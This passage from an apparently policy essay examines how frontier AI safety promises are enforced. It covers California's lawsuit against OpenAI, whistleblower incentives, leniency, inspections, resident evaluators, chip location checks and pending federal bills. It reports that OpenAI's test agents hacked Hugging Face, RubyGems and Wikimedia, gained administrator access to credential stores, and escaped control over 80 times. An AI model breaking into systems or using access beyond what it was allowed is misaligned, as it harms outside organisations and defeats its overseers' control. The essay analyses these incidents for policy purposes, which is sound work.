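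The most detailed promises may have the least legal force. In February 2026, critics of GPT-5.3-Codex treated the Preparedness Framework as binding under SB 53. Since May, OpenAI has named the Frontier Governance Framework as its legal document. In it, OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards but doesn't list the ones for each tier. The state would therefore find a similar dispute harder to win today, unless OpenAI had also misled the public about what it was doing.

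Two researchers, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate commitments that reduced returns. Gallagher cites their prediction and a remark by Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, that the company couldn't make commitments alone while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

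### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The first major enforcement action came in a case with an outside victim. On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents in which the company's agents had acted without permission. According to his office's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the suit alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The state filed it 118 days after OpenAI publicly admitted that its agents were responsible for the attack.

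The complaint is based on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Both are older than SB 53, which is not among the laws listed on the complaint's first page. The state's position had been that the Hugging Face incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, which may explain why it turned to broader laws.

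Unfair competition law offers a way to enforce a voluntary promise. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but failed to follow its own internal policies. If a court agrees that those assurances were misleading, it won't matter that no AI law required OpenAI to make them. But the state will have to prove both what OpenAI led people to believe and what happened inside the company.

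The complaint describes many incidents besides the attack on Hugging Face. The Next Web's *California sues OpenAI over the rogue AI agents that hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists earlier ones at RubyGems, which stores code for programmers, and at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. In another case, agents gained administrator access to important OpenAI systems, including its store of login credentials. OpenAI has warned dozens more organisations about intrusions by its agents.

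OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to the state but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The public therefore knew of about a third at most, even after months of intense attention. Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* reports that the total is also higher than the number outside researchers had found by themselves. These figures show that a company can know of many failures that outsiders don't, but they don't give a detection rate for breaches, because losing control of an agent doesn't necessarily break a promise.

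#### The dispute over subpoenas

California Attorney General Bonta's office opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, on 30 September. The office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring whether the wider AI industry complied with California law. It sued OpenAI 47 days after serving the subpoena.

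California accuses OpenAI of stonewalling. According to the complaint, OpenAI had answered the state's subpoenas with some public information, its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside organisations. The state's Attorney General says these messages gave only high-level descriptions of selected incidents. According to Huo, the state also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

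OpenAI disputes this account. According to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had engaged "constructively" with the Attorney General's office and would continue to share information. He also said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. That reply has some support, since Anthropic and Meta have both reported that their own AI systems broke into places they shouldn't have, but it doesn't address the claim that OpenAI misled people about its testing.

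Outsiders can't yet tell whose account of the subpoenas is right, because they haven't seen everything OpenAI sent. As the case proceeds, the court can order the company to produce more. If OpenAI did withhold the records, the delay would show that a power to demand documents is less useful when the company can take months to hand them over.

#### What OpenAI could lose

The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. It also wants the company to return improperly obtained money and give up any profits from the violations. The civil penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

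The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 incidents once against each of the two defendants, the penalties would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000. If it counted each misled customer, again against both defendants, and OpenAI had misled a million, the penalties would be $5 billion. A developer deciding how much to spend on safety can't easily tell how large a penalty it faces.

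A court order could matter more than the money because, if a judge required OpenAI to isolate or monitor its tests in a particular way, the company could no longer change that rule by publishing a new framework. Xinhua reports that OpenAI says it has already begun to isolate its test environments further, restrict internet access and add monitoring.

Florida's Attorney General sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that it had released ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* describes reports that the US Federal Trade Commission was likely to step up an investigation of OpenAI and other developers. These cases, like California's, rely at least partly on suspected harm to consumers or the public. By early December 2026, no penalty under SB 53 was publicly known, and no court had ruled on California's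 claims against OpenAI.

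## What would raise the chance of detection, and at what cost?

Better detection would matter most for breaches that leave no public trace, such as neglected security or research during a promised pause. The main proposals improve different steps between a breach and its penalty, and all of them have drawbacks.

| Proposal | Step it improves most | Commitments it helps most | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
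| Protect and reward staff who report | Noticing, and proof if they have documents | Pauses, weight security, test results | Mistaken reports, and the rewards themselves |
| Lower penalties for companies that confess | Noticing, tracing and proof | Weight security and other failures the company discovers itself | Breaking a promise may become cheaper |
| Random inspections | Noticing | Weight security, test results | Skilled inspectors' time |
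| Evaluators inside companies | Noticing and proof | Pauses, test results | More people with access to secrets |
| Chip location checks | Noticing and tracing | Compute thresholds | Changes to chips, and less privacy for their owners |
| Approval before release | Noticing and proof, because a missing approval is obvious | Pauses, test results | Delay, and more power for the government |

### Staff who report wrongdoing

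Employees can see breaches that no satellite image or published document would reveal. SB 53 protects staff who manage the risk of critical incidents. It also requires large developers to give these staff an anonymous way to report inside the company and monthly updates on the company's response. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of suspected lawbreaking but not of broken voluntary promises.

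In the European Union, staff can report suspected breaches of the AI Act to the Commission's AI Office through a secure channel, which opened in November 2025 and accepts anonymous reports. Since August 2026, EU whistleblower law has protected people who report such breaches, including contractors and former employees. The law may do little to protect someone who works in San Francisco.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors throughout the United States, as Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. They would need to act in good faith but would not have to prove that anyone broke the law. The bill also covers security vulnerabilities, so an employee could report poorly protected model weights before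 anyone stole them.

Senator Chris Coons' office, in *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), says the bill would protect staff who report that a company failed to respond to a substantial danger to public safety. Such reports could cover some broken promises that no law requires a company to keep. The office also argues that severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage staff from going to the government. According to congress.wiki's unofficial summary, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the bill would stop companies from using contracts to waive these protections. Employees who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, and sue if it failed to act. They could get their jobs back and double back pay.

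Workers in nuclear and airline safety already have whistleblower protections specific to their industries, according to Whistleblower Network News's *Congress Introduces “Urgently Needed” AI Whistleblower Bill*. The bill to protect AI whistleblowers has six cosponsors but has made no recorded progress since the Senate sent it to a committee the day it was introduced, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes first.

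Legal protection may not be enough to get employees to report violations. In the fraud cases that Dyck and colleagues studied, employees exposed a much larger share of frauds where the law paid them to, and new legal protections made no visible difference. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest paying for verified information about AI violations, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does when it pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the sanctions that result from their information. Three people received $83 million for exposing the misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch, which led to a $415 million settlement.

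A share of the fine is a weak incentive to report when fines are small. Suppose reporting would cost an AI engineer $2 million in lost pay and stock, and a report has a 50% chance of leading to a fine. The reward would have to exceed $4 million to be worth the risk. At a 30% share, the fine would have to exceed $13 million, but California's maximum is $1 million per violation. A fixed reward, perhaps funded by a levy on large developers, would avoid this problem. It would also remove a reason to delay reporting, since an employee paid a share of the fine may gain by waiting for the breach to grow.

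### How likely is it that someone reports?

Suppose that 20 people know of a breach and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^20 = 64%

If a reward doubles each person's chance of reporting from 5% to 10%, the overall chance of detection rises to 88%. If the company instead lets only five people know, and each still has a 5% chance of reporting, the overall chance falls to 23%.

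These figures assume that each person decides independently whether to report, which may be wrong because people in the same company share the same pressures. Suppose that in half of companies staff are too frightened or loyal to report anything, while in the other half each person has a 10% chance of reporting. The average chance per person is still 5%, but the chance that someone reports drops from 64% to 44%. A company can also choose its most loyal people for a secret project.

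People may also wait for somebody else to take the risk, a problem that game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. Let B be the value that each person places on having the breach exposed, c the personal cost of reporting it, and N the number of people who know. In the equilibrium where everyone behaves alike, the chance that nobody reports is

(c/B)^(N/(N − 1))

If the benefit of exposure is twice the burden of reporting, someone reports 75% of the time when two people know, but only 52% of the time when 20 do. Exposure is less likely in the larger group because each member relies more on the others to report. Rewarding the first person to report would weaken this reason to wait.

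Wasil and colleagues also suggest regular interviews, in case a company or government stops its staff from contacting the authorities. If inspectors interview everyone, the employer can't easily tell who talked.

### Lower penalties for companies that confess

A company usually learns of its own failures before anyone else. Reducing the penalty for failures it reports could encourage it to disclose them, but could also make a deliberate breach profitable.

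Take a breach that gains a developer $50 million, with a sanction of $1 billion and a 10% chance of detection. The expected sanction is $100 million, so the threat deters the breach. Now suppose that the law offers a reduced penalty, R, to a company that confesses before anyone else reports it. Once it has broken its promise, the company does better by confessing if R is less than p × S. But a company that plans to confess compares its gain with R, so R also has to be larger than the gain. The discount works when

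g < R < p × S

| Reduced penalty | Would the company confess after a breach? | Average result of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Gains $50 million |
| $30 million | Yes | Gains $20 million |
| $80 million | Yes | Loses $30 million |
| $150 million | No | Loses $50 million |

If a company that confesses pays a reduced penalty of $80 million, it still loses money by breaking its promise, and the authorities learn of any breach. Full immunity would let the company break its promise, confess and keep the $50 million. The law could safely offer a lower penalty if it also took away the gain, but a court can't easily take away a research lead.

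If the chance of detection were 4%, the expected sanction would be $40 million and the breach would be profitable even without a discount. A reduced penalty just under $40 million would then persuade companies to confess breaches they were going to commit anyway, with almost no loss of deterrence. California's fines leave little room for such an offer, because a company facing a $1 million fine and a 10% chance of detection would confess only if the state cut the fine by more than 90%.

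The case for a discount is stronger when the company didn't plan the failure. A developer that discovers stolen weights or an escaped agent is too late to prevent the failure and can only choose whether to tell anyone. A discount that shrinks each day would give it a reason to report quickly, though a very generous discount would also reduce its reason to invest in security.

Competition authorities' experience with cartels suggests that companies confess mostly when they already fear an investigation. Harrington and Chang (2015), in *When Can We Expect a Corporate Leniency Program to Result in Fewer Cartels?*, showed in a mathematical model that leniency for companies that confess can increase the number of cartels. Confessions take up the authority's time, so it may win fewer of its other cases. Suppose an authority discovers 20% of breaches, investigates all of those and wins 80% of the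 cases, which gives a 16% chance of punishment. If handling many confessions cuts its success rate to 50%, a company that stays silent faces only a 10% chance. In their model, the number of confessions is therefore a poor measure of a leniency program's success. An AI regulator that offered leniency would need enough staff to keep pursuing the companies that don't confess.

### Random inspections and resident evaluators

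Inspectors who arrive unannounced can question staff and check records before the company has time to prepare. Wasil and colleagues would also let them audit records of training runs and possibly review code.

Random visits are most likely to expose long breaches. Suppose an inspector makes four visits a year at random times, and each visit has a 60% chance of exposing a breach that is under way. If the visits are independent, a breach that lasts all year has a 97% chance of being discovered, while one that lasts a month has about a 19% chance. A developer could finish a large training run or a short forbidden research project between visits.

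Evaluators who work inside the company all year could see short breaches too. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for such evaluators in September 2026, he admitted that in the company's own safety reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", as Ball (2026) notes in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Amodei reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the evaluators Anthropic had promised to host had started work by late November.

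Resident evaluators would help most with pauses and internal deployment, where outsiders have almost no evidence. They could also prove a breach more easily than an outsider, because they would have seen what the company knew at the time. They would be less useful for detecting a project that the company hid from most of its staff. They might come to see problems as the company does after years in the same office, so they may need to rotate between companies.

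### Checking where chips are

Location checks could help detect hidden computing power, which an evaluator at a company's headquarters would not see. As described earlier, a chip would answer signals from servers at known places, and its replies could show that it had left its declared site. The checks would also help investigators trace a diverted chip, because its last reply would show where it had been and the sales record would identify the buyer.

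The dispute over Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting chips, shows why regular location checks could be useful. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned whether Nvidia had counted every chip it shipped there, as its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Huang said he had been unaware of any diversion to China. Location checks would have produced a record that did not depend on Nvidia's count.

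Some chips will fail to reply for innocent reasons, such as a fault or a power cut. Suppose 1,000 chips in a large data centre are silent for these reasons, and the operator has secretly removed another 100. An inspector who asks to see 30 of the 1,100 silent chips, chosen at random, has about a 94% chance of picking at least one that was removed. The location system would therefore still need physical inspections, but they could be small.

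Wasil and colleagues warn that methods built into hardware may need more research and that nobody knows how well some of them would work in practice. Chip makers would also have to agree to them. A cheating state could use older chips or make its own. A chip's location doesn't show what it is doing, so inspectors would need other evidence, such as power readings, to recognise training.

### What politicians and companies propose

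By early December 2026, Congress was considering three serious bills on frontier AI, and companies had made new voluntary promises. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who would check | Does it act before a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Auditors that the companies hire | No |
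| Amodei's outline | Government or licensed testers, and evaluators inside companies | Yes, for training and release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Only when the government blocks a model |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Yes, for release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Partly: evaluators test models before internal or public use, and the government can block release |

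Under a voluntary accord, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls a month later. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Anyone will be able to see whether a company has named an auditor, but not how much work the auditor has done.

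#### Amodei's outline

Amodei's November essay outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier, and Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter summary, lists its five parts. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they begin to train a frontier model or use one internally. Government or licensed private testers would examine models and could block both training and release. Companies would host resident evaluators, an arrangement based on bank supervision. They would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Finally, a developer could not train or deploy a model above certain capability thresholds unless its safety and security had improved to match.

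Anthropic has already adopted a shorter wait. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research on making future models more capable. The wait could lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026). Amodei calls such steps experiments and has not made them permanent commitments. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly short and wants development to stop.

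Outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether Anthropic had kept this promise. Staff may use the new model for safety and security work during the 14 days, and the same experiment can sometimes serve both safety and capability research. Only someone inside could check what staff were using the model for. A longer wait would be easier to inspect. An inspector who visits on one random day in every 30 would have a 47% chance of visiting during a 14-day wait, but would visit about twice during a 60-day wait.

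#### The three bills

FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the bills and sets no binding federal safety standards. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan led the original version, which Obernolte's office announced in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. The government would still enforce the bill mostly after the fact, although it could act against a model before the model caused harm.

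Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR bill would go furthest towards prior approval, as it would require developers to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. In September, Schiff (2026) had also supported a legal requirement for independent monitors inside AI companies, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*.

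Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026 in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and later released a discussion draft. Models would have to meet government safety standards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, could limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight of its research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hashim and colleagues consider the Act the strongest of the three bills, but most of its measures would take 18 months to take effect. The power to issue emergency halting orders would start almost immediately.

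Prior approval solves much of the detection problem for public releases, because anyone can see a model that is on sale without a licence. It does less for secret training or internal use, where a company could fail to apply without anyone noticing. SAFE's resident evaluators would help detect such cases, and Amodei's power to block internal training would depend on similar access.

Requiring approval also shifts the regulator's task from catching breaches to judging models correctly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a release gate is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to assess each model. If five companies each released six models a year, and one team needed four weeks to test each model, the testing would take 120 team-weeks a year, enough work for about three teams. Testing models before internal use as well might make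 the workload several times larger. An understaffed agency would have to delay safe models or approve some that it had barely tested.

### Objections and replies

Companies worry that closer checks will expose their secrets. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, said the audits and data sharing in an early version of FRONTIER could put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Evaluators could reduce this risk by working on the company's own machines and taking no copies away. In a large company, adding a few evaluators also makes a leak only slightly more likely. If each of 1,000 employees has a 0.1% chance of leaking a secret in a year, adding ten equally trustworthy evaluators raises the chance of a leak from 63.2% to 63.6%. The risk is greater if the same evaluators visit rival companies,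 or if they see secrets that only a few employees know.

Evaluators may also become too friendly with the companies they check. Supporters of private verification, such as Andrew Freedman of Fathom, want a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world results, according to a statement published by Capitol Releases. But competition can reward leniency if companies choose their own verifiers, as polluting plants did in Gujarat. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with only about five frontier companies, government testing could be faster and more independent. Evaluators in either system might still hope for a job at one of those companies, so a waiting period before they could join one would be useful.

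The main concern for small firms is cost. A $1 million audit is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 10% for one that earns $10 million. FRONTIER's sponsors reply that its duties depend on a developer's size and that it focuses on a handful of companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). An exemption based on revenue could miss a small company with rich investors that trains a dangerous model. A threshold based on computation would cover that company and still exempt most small firms.

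An increase in reports will also bring more false accusations. Suppose that one project in 100 involves a breach, that staff report 64% of those, and that they also mistakenly report 5% of innocent projects. Only about one report in nine would then be correct. The authorities can limit the harm by investigating in private and paying rewards only after a breach is proven. Punishing honest mistakes would reduce false reports, but it would also discourage people who have good reason to suspect a breach and can't prove it.

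The hardest objection is that officials who can enter AI companies and block their models could favour political allies or use what they learn for surveillance and weapons. They might also overlook a breach by a company that the military depends on. Baker and colleagues recommend limiting verification to very large amounts of computing power and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. These safeguards matter particularly for chip checks, because a system that can locate a chip might also be able to switch it off.

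Letting both federal and state governments enforce the rules would provide another safeguard. The July version of FRONTIER would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws. If the federal government and one state each had a 30% chance of acting on a proven breach, and decided independently, at least one would act 51% of the time. Companies would have to follow two sets of rules, but they could not escape all enforcement by winning over one government.
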